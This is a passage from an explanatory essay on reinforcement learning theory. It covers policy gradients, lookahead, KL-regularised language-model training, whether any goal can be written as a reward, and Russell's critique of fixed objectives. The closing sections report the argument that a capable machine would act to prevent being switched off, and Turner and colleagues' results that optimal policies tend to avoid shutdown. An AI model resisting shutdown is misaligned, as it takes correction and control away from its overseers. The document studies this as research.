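The gradient estimates are noisy, but two changes reduce the noise without changing the average. An action can't affect earlier rewards, so the agent can weight each action by only the rewards that follow it. It can also subtract a baseline, a number that may depend on the state but not on the action. Suppose a policy repairs a worn pump with probability 0.5 and acts optimally afterwards, so that repairing returns 64.4 on average and running returns 62.0. If θ is the log-odds of repairing, ∇log π is 0.5 for repairing and −0.5 for running. Without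 a baseline, the two outcomes contribute about +32.2 and −31.0 to the gradient, and the agent needs many samples to find that they average +0.6. With a baseline of 63.2, each outcome contributes +0.6.

The return minus the baseline estimates the advantage, which is how much better the action was than the policy's average. Actor-critic methods learn a value function alongside the policy and use it as the baseline. Policy gradients handle continuous actions easily because they do not require a maximum over all actions. But they follow the local slope of J, so they may settle on a local optimum.

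### Lookahead as a Newton step

Methods that learn a value function or a policy can also use a model when one is available. AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 program for chess, Go and other games, is given the rules, so it can calculate where any sequence of moves leads. *Newton's method for reinforcement learning and model predictive control* (Bertsekas, 2022) divides AlphaZero's design into offline training and online play.

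Offline, AlphaZero runs an approximate form of policy iteration by playing against itself. The outcomes of its games train a value network, which estimates how good a position is for the current player. The program then searches through sequences of moves from many positions and adjusts a policy network towards the moves that turned out best. This produces a better player, and the cycle repeats. Online, AlphaZero builds a tree of moves and countermoves from the current position, applies the value network at the ends of the branches, and picks the move that leads to the best result, rather than simply playing the move its policy network ranks highest. According to Bertsekas, the policy network alone would not beat strong human opponents, but the whole program plays much better than any human.

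Engineers have long used the same arrangement, which they call model predictive control. At each step the controller optimises its actions over the next few steps, adds an estimate of the cost beyond that point, carries out only the first action, and then repeats the process from the new state.

Bertsekas explains the gain from lookahead through Newton's method, a standard way of solving equations. The scalar linear-quadratic problem of the previous section shows how. The next state is x + u, each step costs x² + u², and the Bellman equation reduces to

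P = F(P), where F(P) = 1 + P/(1 + P),

with the solution P = 1.618. Suppose offline training produced the poor estimate 3x² for the future cost. A controller that looks one step ahead minimises x² + u² + 3(x + u)², and so removes 75% of the deviation at every step. The actual cost of this policy is 1.667x². The estimate was 85% too high, yet the policy costs only 3% more than the optimal one. A sweep of value iteration starting from 3 would have given 1.75.

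Newton's method solves P = F(P) by replacing the curve F with its tangent at the current guess and solving the resulting linear equation. For any fixed policy of the form u = −Lx, the Bellman equation is linear in P, and F is the lowest of these lines at each point. One-step lookahead selects the policy whose line is lowest at the current guess, and this line is the tangent there. Solving the tangent's linear equation gives the cost of the lookahead policy, which is therefore exactly the result of one Newton step. Close to the solution, the error after a Newton step is proportional to the square of the error before it, so a fairly good value estimate gives a very good policy.

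The result fails when the estimate is too far off. With an estimate of 0, one-step lookahead minimises x² + u², so the controller never acts and the cost is infinite. Looking further ahead fixes this, because each extra step adds a sweep of value iteration before the Newton step. Two-step lookahead with the same estimate gives a cost of 1.667x². For problems with finitely many states and actions and γ below 1, a long enough lookahead gives an optimal policy however bad the estimate is. The pump problem needs three-step lookahead if the estimated values are zero, because repair becomes the better choice when three steps remain.

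Bertsekas concludes that online lookahead contributes more to performance than offline training, but the evidence from chess is mixed. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* itself cites a grandmaster-level chess program with 270 million parameters that looks only one step ahead, so a large enough network can apparently replace much of the search. The same paper notes that Newton's method has more complicated convergence properties in zero-sum games, because the Bellman equation then contains both a maximum and a minimum. Chess and Go are zero-sum games, so the mathematics applies less directly to AlphaZero than to a controller that faces no opponent. Random events also limit lookahead. In backgammon, every dice roll multiplies the number of branches, and Tesauro's TD-Gammon program of the 1990s searched only one or two moves ahead. Its 1996 version compensated by simulating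 the continuation of many games.

### KL-regularised control

Training often starts from a policy that already does many things well, such as a language model that has learned from a large body of text. The designer then wants more reward without losing what the policy can already do. KL-regularised control adds a charge for moving away from this reference policy, written π₀. For a single choice among options y, the problem is to

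maximise Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)].

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for departing from π₀.

Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, gives a short derivation of the solution. The probabilities must add up to 1, so add a Lagrange multiplier λ for this constraint and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

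r(y) − β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] − β − λ = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) times a factor that is the same for every y. The constraint fixes this factor, so

π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β).

The objective is strictly concave, so this is the only maximum. In the table, three answers A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the reference policy gives the highest probability to the worst one.

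| Policy | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| β = 10 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| β = 1 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.035 | 0.963 |

An answer to which π₀ gives no probability keeps a probability of zero, however large its reward.

The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with π₀ as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, they stress, so better rewards or more exploration would not prevent it. Researchers had observed that maximising reward alone made output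 less fluent and less varied in tasks from translation to code generation. Korbak and colleagues add that methods that bring a model close to a target distribution without maximising a reward obtain comparable results. They attribute the success of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty to the target distribution.

One can still write the KL-regularised objective as an expected reward by counting β log[π₀(y)/π(y)] as part of the reward. But this reward depends on the policy's own probabilities, which an MDP doesn't allow, so a KL-regularised agent does not maximise expected reward in the ordinary sense. The argument has less practical force when the user needs one correct answer, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that there is a case for caring only about the best output in tasks such as translation.

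Levine extends the link with inference to many steps. He adds a variable to each time step that marks the step as "optimal" with probability proportional to exp(r), and asks which actions are likely given that every step was optimal. If the environment is deterministic, the answer is the policy that maximises reward plus entropy, a measure of how random the policy is. This is KL-regularised control with a uniform reference policy and β = 1. The values satisfy a Bellman equation in which a soft maximum, log Σ exp Q(s, a), replaces the ordinary maximum.

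In a random environment, conditioning on success inflates the probability of good luck as well as of good actions. Suppose a risky action leads with equal probability to a state of value 2 or a state of value −10, while a safe action leads to a state of value 0. The risky action has an expected value of −4, but conditioning on success values it at log(0.5e² + 0.5e⁻¹⁰) ≈ 1.3, so the agent would take the risk. Levine corrects this by holding the transition probabilities fixed and letting only the policy adapt. This is a form of variational inference, a search for the best approximation within a restricted family, and it restores the expected value of −4.

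### Language-model training as control

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In control terms, the state is the prompt and the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model. The transition appends the token to the text. The state contains the entire history, so the Markov assumption holds. The reward is usually zero until the response is complete, when the whole text receives a score r.

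In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a reward model, a second network trained on people's comparisons of responses. For tasks such as mathematics and programming, developers can instead use an automatic checker that compares the final answer with a known one or runs the code against tests. Fan points out that the KL-regularised objective is the same in both cases and only the source of r differs.

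Because appending a token is deterministic, one can also treat the whole response as a single action, as in the table of three answers. The solution for whole responses then determines the best policy for each token. Let V(h) be β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's possible completions of the text h. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each token by exp([V(h′) − V(h)]/β), where h′ is the text with that token added. It favours tokens that improve the prospects of a high score, which V measures as a value function does in any control problem.

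Nobody can calculate V for realistic texts, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5000 possible responses of 1,000 tokens. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that developers instead use approximate optimisers such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update changes the policy. Another common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline. If two of eight responses pass a checker that awards 1 or 0, the baseline is 0.25, so before any rescaling the passing responses have an advantage of 0.75 and the failing ones an advantage of −0.25. Fan notes that these methods optimise surrogates for the KL-regularised objective.

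Fan also describes how to approach the same solution by supervised learning. The developer samples responses from the reference model, weights each one by exp(r/β), and trains the model to imitate the weighted sample. In experiments on the Qwen3 models with matched budgets, this reward-weighted training performed about as well as standard methods.

### Acting over many steps with tools

When a language model only writes a reply, the control problem ends with that reply. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey of more than five hundred works, calls this a degenerate single-step MDP. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) notes that ordinary training from human feedback often treats each response as an independent instance. The objective then leaves out how a reply affects the rest of the conversation.

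Developers now also train models to act in a loop, for instance to fix a bug by reading files, editing code and running tests. Each action changes what the model sees next, and the environment contains things the model hasn't seen, such as unopened files, so the problem is a POMDP. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), the model receives an observation and a goal in ordinary language. It writes a chain of reasoning and then an action, which the environment carries out before returning the next observation. The model receives a reward only at the end, for completing the task.

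*Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) defines a similar problem, in which each action is either a piece of text or a tool call. Its formal definition includes a discount factor, but the training objective is the final reward alone. A success after five steps therefore counts as much as one after fifty, so training does not favour finishing quickly unless the designer adds an incentive for it.

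A full solution would calculate a belief about everything the model can't see. In practice, the network takes the transcript of earlier observations and actions as its input and has to learn in training to extract what matters. Policy gradients can train it this way because they don't need the Markov assumption. They can also teach a model to gather information. If runs in which the model reads the error log succeed more often, training makes reading the log more likely, even though reading it doesn't itself fix anything.

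But long tasks make learning harder. When fifty actions share one reward, the basic policy gradient credits every action in a successful run equally, including the mistakes. Tools also make outcomes random again, since a search may return different pages or a server may fail. Levine's warning about luck then applies to reward-weighted imitation of whole runs. This method favours actions that sometimes lead to a very high score, even if their average result is poor.

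### Where practice departs from the theory

The proof that Q-learning converges assumes a table in which each entry changes independently. Large problems require function approximation, which replaces the table with a formula or network that has far fewer parameters. An update for one state then changes the estimates for others. In the early 1990s, Sutton and colleagues wrote that the effect on convergence was unknown, even for functions that are linear in their parameters.

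Value estimates can grow without limit even in a problem with two states. Suppose state A always leads to state B, B ends the process, and all rewards are zero, so both values should be zero. The learner uses a single parameter w and estimates the value of A as w and the value of B as 2w. With γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, an update at A changes w by 0.1 × (0.9 × 2w − w), an increase of 8%. An update at B reduces w by 40%. If the learner updates both states equally often, w shrinks to zero. If it updates A seven or more times for every update of B, w grows without limit. An agent that learns only from its own current behaviour would update A and B equally often here, but one that learns from selected or stored data might not. Practical systems use various techniques to keep learning stable, but these generally lack a proof of convergence for large networks.

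Exploration also falls far short of what the theorem requires. No language model can try every token after every possible text. It learns from responses it already produces with some frequency. In principle it gives every response some probability, but *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that the probability of a whole sequence can be astronomically small. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight samples contains a success less than 1% of the time. When all eight fail, they have the same score, so their advantages are zero and GRPO learns nothing from the reward. This is one reason developers first train models on worked examples. Fan argues that methods that reweight samples practically cannot avoid such a warm-up, and finds that methods that behave almost identically when good responses are common diverge when good responses are rare.

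Even with ample exploration, a trained network is not guaranteed to be optimal. Policy gradients can stop at a local optimum, the network may be unable to represent the best policy, and training ends when the budget runs out. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between specifying the wrong target and failing to reach the right one through training. Theorems about optimal policies concern only the target. How closely a large trained system approaches it is an empirical question, and checking directly would require the optimal values, which nobody can calculate.

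## The view that any goal can be written as reward to be maximised

Defining an agent as a maximiser of expected reward covers all agents only if rewards can express every goal an agent might have. In 2004, Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, described intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) points out that if he and Sutton are both right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

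### One reward, many abilities

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton made a further claim, about where intelligence comes from. Researchers often give each ability a goal of its own, such as parsing sentences for language or picking out objects for perception. Silver and his co-authors proposed that maximising one generic reward is enough to produce most or all of these abilities. A squirrel that maximises the food it eats has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and deal with rivals. A kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness needs a different but equally wide range of skills. They concluded that powerful reinforcement learning agents could be a route to artificial general intelligence. (In 2025 Silver and Sutton added a proposal for making such agents safe, which belongs with the debate over fixed objectives in the next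 section.)

Either this claim or the reward hypothesis could be false while the other is true. Some goals might have no equivalent reward even if maximising other rewards produces intelligence. Or every goal might have an equivalent reward, but agents that learn from reward alone might need far too much experience to become intelligent. "Reward is enough" is an unproven prediction about what learning would produce. Language models are not a clean test of it because they acquire many of their abilities by imitating text before being trained on a reward.

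### AIXI

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which he proposed in 2000, is a mathematical definition of an agent that maximises reward in an environment it knows almost nothing about beforehand. At each step k the agent takes an action a_k and receives an observation o_k and a reward r_k. Its life ends at step m. At step t it chooses

a_t = arg max over a_t of Σ over o_t, r_t of … max over a_m of Σ over o_m, r_m of [ r_t + … + r_m ] × Σ over q of 2^(−ℓ(q)),

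where the last sum runs over every program q for which U(q, a_1 … a_m) = o_1 r_1 … o_m r_m. The formula is easiest to read from the inside outwards.

- U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.
- q is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. Each program is therefore a candidate model of the environment. The condition on q keeps only the programs that reproduce everything the agent has experienced so far and then generate the particular future under consideration.
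- ℓ(q) is the length of the program in bits. The weight 2^(−ℓ(q)) halves with every extra bit, so simpler models count for more.
- r_t + … + r_m is the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life in that future.
- Each Σ over observations and rewards averages over what the environment might do next, and each max picks the best action at that point. Alternating them is dynamic programming applied to whole histories instead of states.
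- arg max at the front returns the best action itself rather than its value.

Suppose AIXI has one action left and only two programs fit its experience, one of 10 bits and one of 13. The shorter program has 8 times the weight, so AIXI gives it a probability of 8/9 of being correct. One action earns 1 if the shorter program is correct and 0 otherwise. The other earns 10 if the longer program is correct and 0 otherwise. Their expected rewards are 0.89 and 1.11, so AIXI takes the second action, although it will probably earn nothing.

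AIXI is a dual controller in Feldbaum's sense, because later actions in its formula can depend on observations the agent hasn't made yet. Its prior covers every computable environment, and the programs that represent these environments can use the whole history, so AIXI doesn't need the Markov assumption.

No computer can carry out the calculation, although researchers have built restricted approximations that play simple games such as a partially observable version of Pac-Man. The claim that AIXI is the best possible agent has also weakened. Hutter proved that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter showed that every policy has this property, and that a stricter version depends on the choice of U. AIXI still gives a precise meaning to maximising reward in an unknown world. But it receives its reward as an input,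 so its definition can't establish that every goal can be written as a reward.

### From preferences to rewards

Bowling and colleagues asked exactly which goals can be written as reward to be maximised. They define a transition as one observation followed by one action, and a history as a finite sequence of transitions. A goal is a preference ordering over probability distributions of histories. This ordering does not depend on the environment, which only limits the histories that can occur. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, the distribution of histories it produces is always at least as good.

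The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. A, B and C stand for any three distributions of histories.

- **Completeness:** either A is at least as good as B, or B is at least as good as A. Both may hold, which is indifference, but having no view isn't allowed.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
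- **Independence:** mixing A and B with the same chance of C does not change their order. Someone who prefers tea to coffee must also prefer a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. This rules out infinitely good and infinitely bad outcomes.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if some utility function u ranks every distribution by its expected utility. The scale and zero point of u are arbitrary. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) conclude that a reward of 7 has no meaning in itself. They compare rewards to the form of a sentence and the preference ordering to its meaning.

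The four axioms already guarantee a reward of some kind. If the agent has lived through history h and transition t follows, its reward can be the resulting increase in utility. But this reward may depend on everything in h, so the agent or its designer would have to remember the whole past. A Markov reward depends only on the latest transition, and it requires a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Write t·A for the distribution in which transition t comes first and a history from A follows. The axiom requires indifference between two gambles:

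- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A.

Setting their expected utilities equal and multiplying by 1 + γ(t) gives

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)].

Putting t first therefore multiplies every difference in utility by the same factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1. It can shrink the agent's preference between two futures or remove it, but never reverse it. Now let A be a single history h and B the empty history, whose utility is set to 0, and write r(t) for the utility of t on its own. The equation becomes

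u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

This recursion has the same form as the Bellman equation. The Markov reward theorem of Bowling and colleagues states that preferences can be written in this form if and only if they satisfy all five axioms.

The preferences determine the discount factor γ(t), which may vary between transitions. For example, a value of 0 can mark the end of a game.

### A goal that fails

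Suppose an agent acts twice, choosing A or B each time, and its goal is to do one A and one B, in either order. The histories AB and BA have utility 1, while AA and BB have utility 0. If a Markov reward existed, the recursion would give

u(AB) − u(AA) = γ(A)(r(B) − r(A)) = 1

u(BA) − u(BB) = γ(B)(r(A) − r(B)) = 1.

The second line is the same as γ(B)(r(B) − r(A)) = −1. Since neither γ can be negative, the first equation holds only if r(B) > r(A) and the second only if r(A) > r(B), so no reward function satisfies both. The goal violates the fifth axiom because the agent should prefer B after A and A after B, so the first transition reverses its preference about the second.

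*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a version of this failure in which the agent also sees which state it is in. There are two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it takes different actions in the two states. If the environment alternates between the states whatever the agent does, the return is a sum of one part from each state. The two acceptable policies together use every state–action combination once, and so do the two unacceptable ones, so both pairs have the same total value. If both acceptable policies are optimal, both unacceptable ones must be too.

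The usual reply is to enlarge the state. If the state records the first action, "B after A" and "B after B" become different transitions. A reward of 1 for either "B after A" or "A after B" then expresses the goal. This works for any goal that satisfies the first four axioms, provided the state can record enough of the history.

Including history in the state leads to the curse of dimensionality, because the number of states can grow exponentially. An agent that must do each of 20 jobs once, in any order, needs a record of which jobs it has done, and that record has 2^20 possible values, about a million. If the reward may depend on any detail of the history, two possible transitions per step give about 10^15 histories after 50 steps. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on whole histories are a reasonable target for learning. A reward machine needs fewer states because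 it is a small automaton that tracks only the facts the goal depends on. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) describes such machines as a recent trend and notes that software can translate logical specifications into them automatically.

Enlarging the state also makes the hypothesis less informative. Bowling and colleagues call it trivially true for preferences that satisfy the first four axioms, if the reward may depend on the whole history. Knowing that some reward exists is little help to a designer when that reward may be too complicated to write down or learn from.

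### How much a Markov reward can express

Whether every task can be written as a reward depends on what counts as a task. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that if a task is just one deterministic, stationary policy, a Markov reward can always make that policy optimal. For example, the designer can give a reward of 1 for the action the policy would take and 0 for any other. They consider this definition too weak because training will probably produce an imperfect policy, so the reward should also rank imperfect policies correctly.

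Abel and colleagues studied three richer kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking of trajectories. For each kind, they proved that some combinations of environment and task have no suitable Markov reward. One is the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Every direction is acceptable in every cell, so the reward can't tell a steady walk from a wandering one. (Abel and Ho restate the theorem as if every finite environment had such a task. That is too strong, since in an environment with a single state a reward can make any set of actions optimal.)

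Abel and colleagues tested how common the problem is by drawing random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, in small environments that usually had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share with one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. These figures can't show how often a designer would meet the problem, because random sets of policies are unlike the goals people usually have.

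They also gave a polynomial-time algorithm that constructs a reward for a task or reports that none exists. It compares the acceptable policies with those that differ from them by one action, and searches for a reward that separates the two groups. The algorithm requires a model of how the environment works. A task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

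### The contested axioms

Some objections to the reward hypothesis concern only the fifth axiom, and enlarging the state resolves them. Others concern goals that violate one of the first four axioms, and adding memory to the state cannot make those goals equivalent to maximising a single expected reward.

| Goal | Axiom it violates | Does a larger state help? |
|---|---|---|
| One A and one B, in either order | Temporal γ-indifference | Yes |
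| Highest expected square root of the return | Temporal γ-indifference | Yes |
| High average return with a penalty for variance | Independence | Not in general |
| Highest average return with a limit on average harm | Independence, continuity | No |
| Safety before everything else | Continuity | No |
| Two values that no one can compare | Completeness | No |

A reward function can't represent incomplete preferences, in which some options can't be compared, because for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. The philosopher Ruth Chang discusses virtues such as justice and mercy, which may be impossible to compare. If a judge were indifferent between a just sentence and a merciful one, making the merciful one slightly better would settle the choice, but it may not if the judge can't compare them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that accepting the reward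 hypothesis means giving up goals with incomparable values.

An agent has to act in every situation, so it needs some way of choosing. But a designer who writes a complete reward function sets an exchange rate between justice and mercy that nobody holds. Not everyone accepts the completeness axiom as a requirement of rational choice, and Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without it in 1962.

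**Risk aversion.** Many people would prefer a sure 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble pays 5.5 on average. Economists explain this by a utility that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root, which gives the sure 5 a utility of 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. These preferences satisfy the first four axioms but usually not the fifth. Leaving discounting aside, a payment of 4 adds 2 to the utility of an agent with nothing and only 0.83 to that of an agent that already has 4. A Markov reward for the payment must be the same in both cases.

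Skalse and Abate showed that if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order and γ is at least 0.5, one return must equal the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus a constant. The square root, logarithm or exponential of a return therefore cannot be the return of another Markov reward. *Reward is enough* claims that a scalar reward can represent risk-averse utilities. Both claims can be right, because the agent can record its running total of reward and receive each increase in the square root of that total as its new reward. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that exceptions also exist in some environments where many trajectories are impossible, but constructing the reward would take detailed knowledge of the environment.

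A penalty for variance causes a deeper problem because it violates independence. Suppose the agent's score is its average return minus 4 times the variance. A certain return of 1 scores 1, and a certain return of 0 scores 0. If we replace each with a gamble that gives the original return half the time and 0 otherwise, the first scores 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.5 and the second still scores 0, so their order reverses. Bowling and colleagues discuss a variance penalty in an example where the best action depends on an earlier random reward. They attribute the failure to the fifth axiom and propose a larger state. That can make the best policy optimal in their example, but it can't reproduce how the penalty ranks gambles in general.

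An autonomous taxi should be safe, punctual and economical. A designer can give each objective its own reward and maximise a weighted sum of them. Skalse and Abate proved that a single Markov reward can't combine objectives in any other way. If it ranks policies in the same order as some rule for combining the objectives' expected returns, then a weighted sum of the separate rewards gives that order too. Except in degenerate cases, a Markov reward therefore can't express the goal of maximising the worst-performing objective, maximising the number of objectives that reach a threshold, or maximising one objective subject to a minimum on another.

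Adapting an example by Bowling and colleagues shows why a minimum causes trouble. Driving fast earns 1 and has a safety score of −1, while driving slowly earns 0 and has a safety score of +1. The designer wants the highest average earnings with an average safety score of at least 0. A coin toss between fast and slow is acceptable, and driving fast for certain isn't, so the coin toss is better. Now mix each option with an even chance of driving slowly:

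| Option | Chance of driving fast | Average earnings | Average safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fast for certain | 100% | 1 | −1 |
| Coin toss, mixed with slow | 25% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Fast, mixed with slow | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |

Both mixtures are acceptable, and the one that started with fast driving now earns more, so independence fails. A weighted sum of earnings and safety doesn't capture the goal either, because the taxi would always drive fast at low safety weights and always slowly at high ones. At the weight where the two tie, every mixture scores equally well, including the unsafe ones.

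Bowling and colleagues conclude that such goals do not fit their notion of goals and purposes. That is consistent, but engineers set limits on average emissions or accident rates, and it would be odd to deny that these express a purpose. Bowling and colleagues respond similarly to psychologists' findings that people's choices often violate the axioms, arguing that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone who pursues it. Their theorem shows only what follows if people's goals satisfy the axioms, not that they do.

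*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021), the main reply to *Reward is enough*, argues that intelligent agents need vector rewards, with a separate number for each objective. Suppose three options score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. Any weighted sum ranks one of the first two highest, so an agent that maximises it never picks the balanced option. An agent with a vector reward can also learn about each objective separately and adapt quickly when its priorities change. Silver and his co-authors had defended scalar reward as the general problem, whose solution would cover special cases, but Vamplew and colleagues reply that the scalar is the special case, since it is a vector with one entry. They also believe that maximising a scalar makes unsafe or unethical behaviour more likely, even if it does produce general intelligence.

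There is a strong design argument for vector rewards, but a vector alone doesn't determine an action, because the agent still needs a rule for ranking the vectors. If that rule satisfies the first four axioms, a scalar utility represents it. Vectors therefore add new goals only where the rule breaks one of those axioms or the agent lacks the memory to compute the scalar. They can help considerably in the second case. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, there is a vector of Markov rewards that characterises it, even when no scalar Markov reward can.

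Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology that although evolution may select for reproduction alone, an animal has separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and avoiding pain, which operate on different timescales. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts that having many drives does not refute the reward hypothesis, since a fixed function can combine them and the state can include the animal's present needs. But it argues that a drive sets a minimum to meet rather than a quantity to maximise, and that this violates independence. A minimum that applies at each step need not do so, because a reward of 1 for every step on which food and water are both sufficient is an ordinary Markov reward. A minimum on average food intake, however, would be a constraint like the taxi's. The same paper cites evidence that individual dopamine neurons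 signal errors about different features. This bears on how brains learn, but animals could still behave as if they maximised one number.

A designer may want safety to come before any amount of reward. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on Melvin Hausner's 1954 result that, without continuity, utilities become vectors that the agent compares entry by entry, as a dictionary orders words letter by letter. The second entry matters only if the first is tied. The paper's "Safety First" axiom adds one outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. Two numbers are then enough, one for safety and one for ordinary reward.

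In the paper's general theorem, the recursion keeps its form, u(e·τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ), where e is an event and τ is the sequence that follows, but the reward r is now a vector and the discount Γ a matrix. The first entry of the utility never depends on future reward, though the second can depend on future safety. The paper finds that optimal policies keep many of the convenient properties they have with scalar rewards, unlike optimal policies in problems with constraints.

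If safety has strict priority, an agent must choose a route with a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster over one with a two-in-a-billion chance, however much longer the safer route is. Almost every real action carries some risk, so two options would rarely be exactly equally safe, and the second objective would hardly ever affect the choice. A designer who finds this excessive is willing to trade a little safety for enough reward, and so accepts continuity.

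### Goals about what the agent could do

Skalse and Abate also describe what they call modal tasks, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". The agent never has to go back, but it must keep the option open. Whether it can return depends on the environment's transition probabilities, while an ordinary reward function depends only on states and actions.

In any one environment, a designer can list the states from which the agent cannot go back and penalise each one. Skalse and Abate proved that this always works for a known environment, but that no single reward expresses such a task in all environments, unless the modal part of the task (the condition about what is possible) makes no difference. For example, if a door locks behind a robot in one building and stays open in another, going through it deserves a penalty only in the first. The designer would have to know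 whether the door locks before writing the reward, which gives up the advantage of learning without a model.

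## The view that a fixed objective is the mistake

Even if a suitable reward exists for every goal, a designer still has to find it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks designers have little chance of doing so outside laboratories and artificial settings such as board games. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) concludes that AI researchers should stop building machines that optimise an objective fixed in advance. His alternative still maximises expected reward and keeps the mathematics of control, but changes what information the machine has about its reward.

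### The standard model

Russell calls the usual approach to AI the standard model, in which people define an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. Reinforcement learning and optimal control follow this pattern. Statisticians also follow it when they minimise an expected loss, as do economists when they maximise the utility of individuals or the welfare of groups.

The idea of a fixed objective goes back to Aristotle, who wrote that people deliberate about means and take the end as given. Russell considers this a reasonable account of human rationality, because people's ends are their own. He thinks researchers were wrong to apply it to machines, which are supposed to serve someone else's ends. In Go, the rules define winning exactly, so the difference is harmless. In medicine, the right treatment depends on what patients, families, doctors, insurers and taxpayers want, and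 nobody knows all of this at the start of a case.

A weak machine with a flawed objective does limited damage, and its owner can switch it off. A more capable one finds better ways to raise its score, including ways the designer never thought to forbid. It can also work out that being switched off would stop it from achieving the objective, so Russell expects it to take steps in advance to prevent this. He stresses that competence is enough to cause these problems if people cannot state their preferences completely and correctly, and that the machine needs no consciousness or goals of its own.

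One can accept that objectives are hard to write down and still doubt that a machine would resist being switched off. Some researchers think this fear comes from attributing human instincts to machines. The question is how optimal policies behave, so it can be studied mathematically.

### Counting rewards

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked which actions are optimal under most reward functions in a fixed environment. In a simple case, an agent can either shut down, which is a state it can never leave, or go to a junction, from which it can enter any one of three other permanent states. If the reward for each state is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, and the agent maximises its average reward per step, then only the permanent states matter, and each of the four is equally likely to have the highest reward. Shutdown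 is therefore optimal for 1/4 of draws and the junction for 3/4. With 99 permanent states beyond the junction, the junction would be optimal for 99% of draws.

The agent avoids shutdown because more of the possible best outcomes are reachable if it stays on, so the result doesn't require a survival instinct. It does depend on how heavily the agent weights future rewards, which is set by the discount factor γ. If the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, moving to the junction is optimal with probability 0.5 + 0.25γ. At γ = 0 the probability is 0.5, because the agent compares only the two states it can reach in one step and neither has an advantage. At γ = 0.9 it is 0.725.

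The general theorem doesn't require rewards to be drawn at random. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. If the four permanent states have rewards of 10, 5, 3 and 0, there are 24 arrangements, of which 6 put the 10 on shutdown and 18 put it elsewhere. They say a claim holds for "most" reward functions if, whichever reward function they start with, at least as many arrangements count for it as against it.

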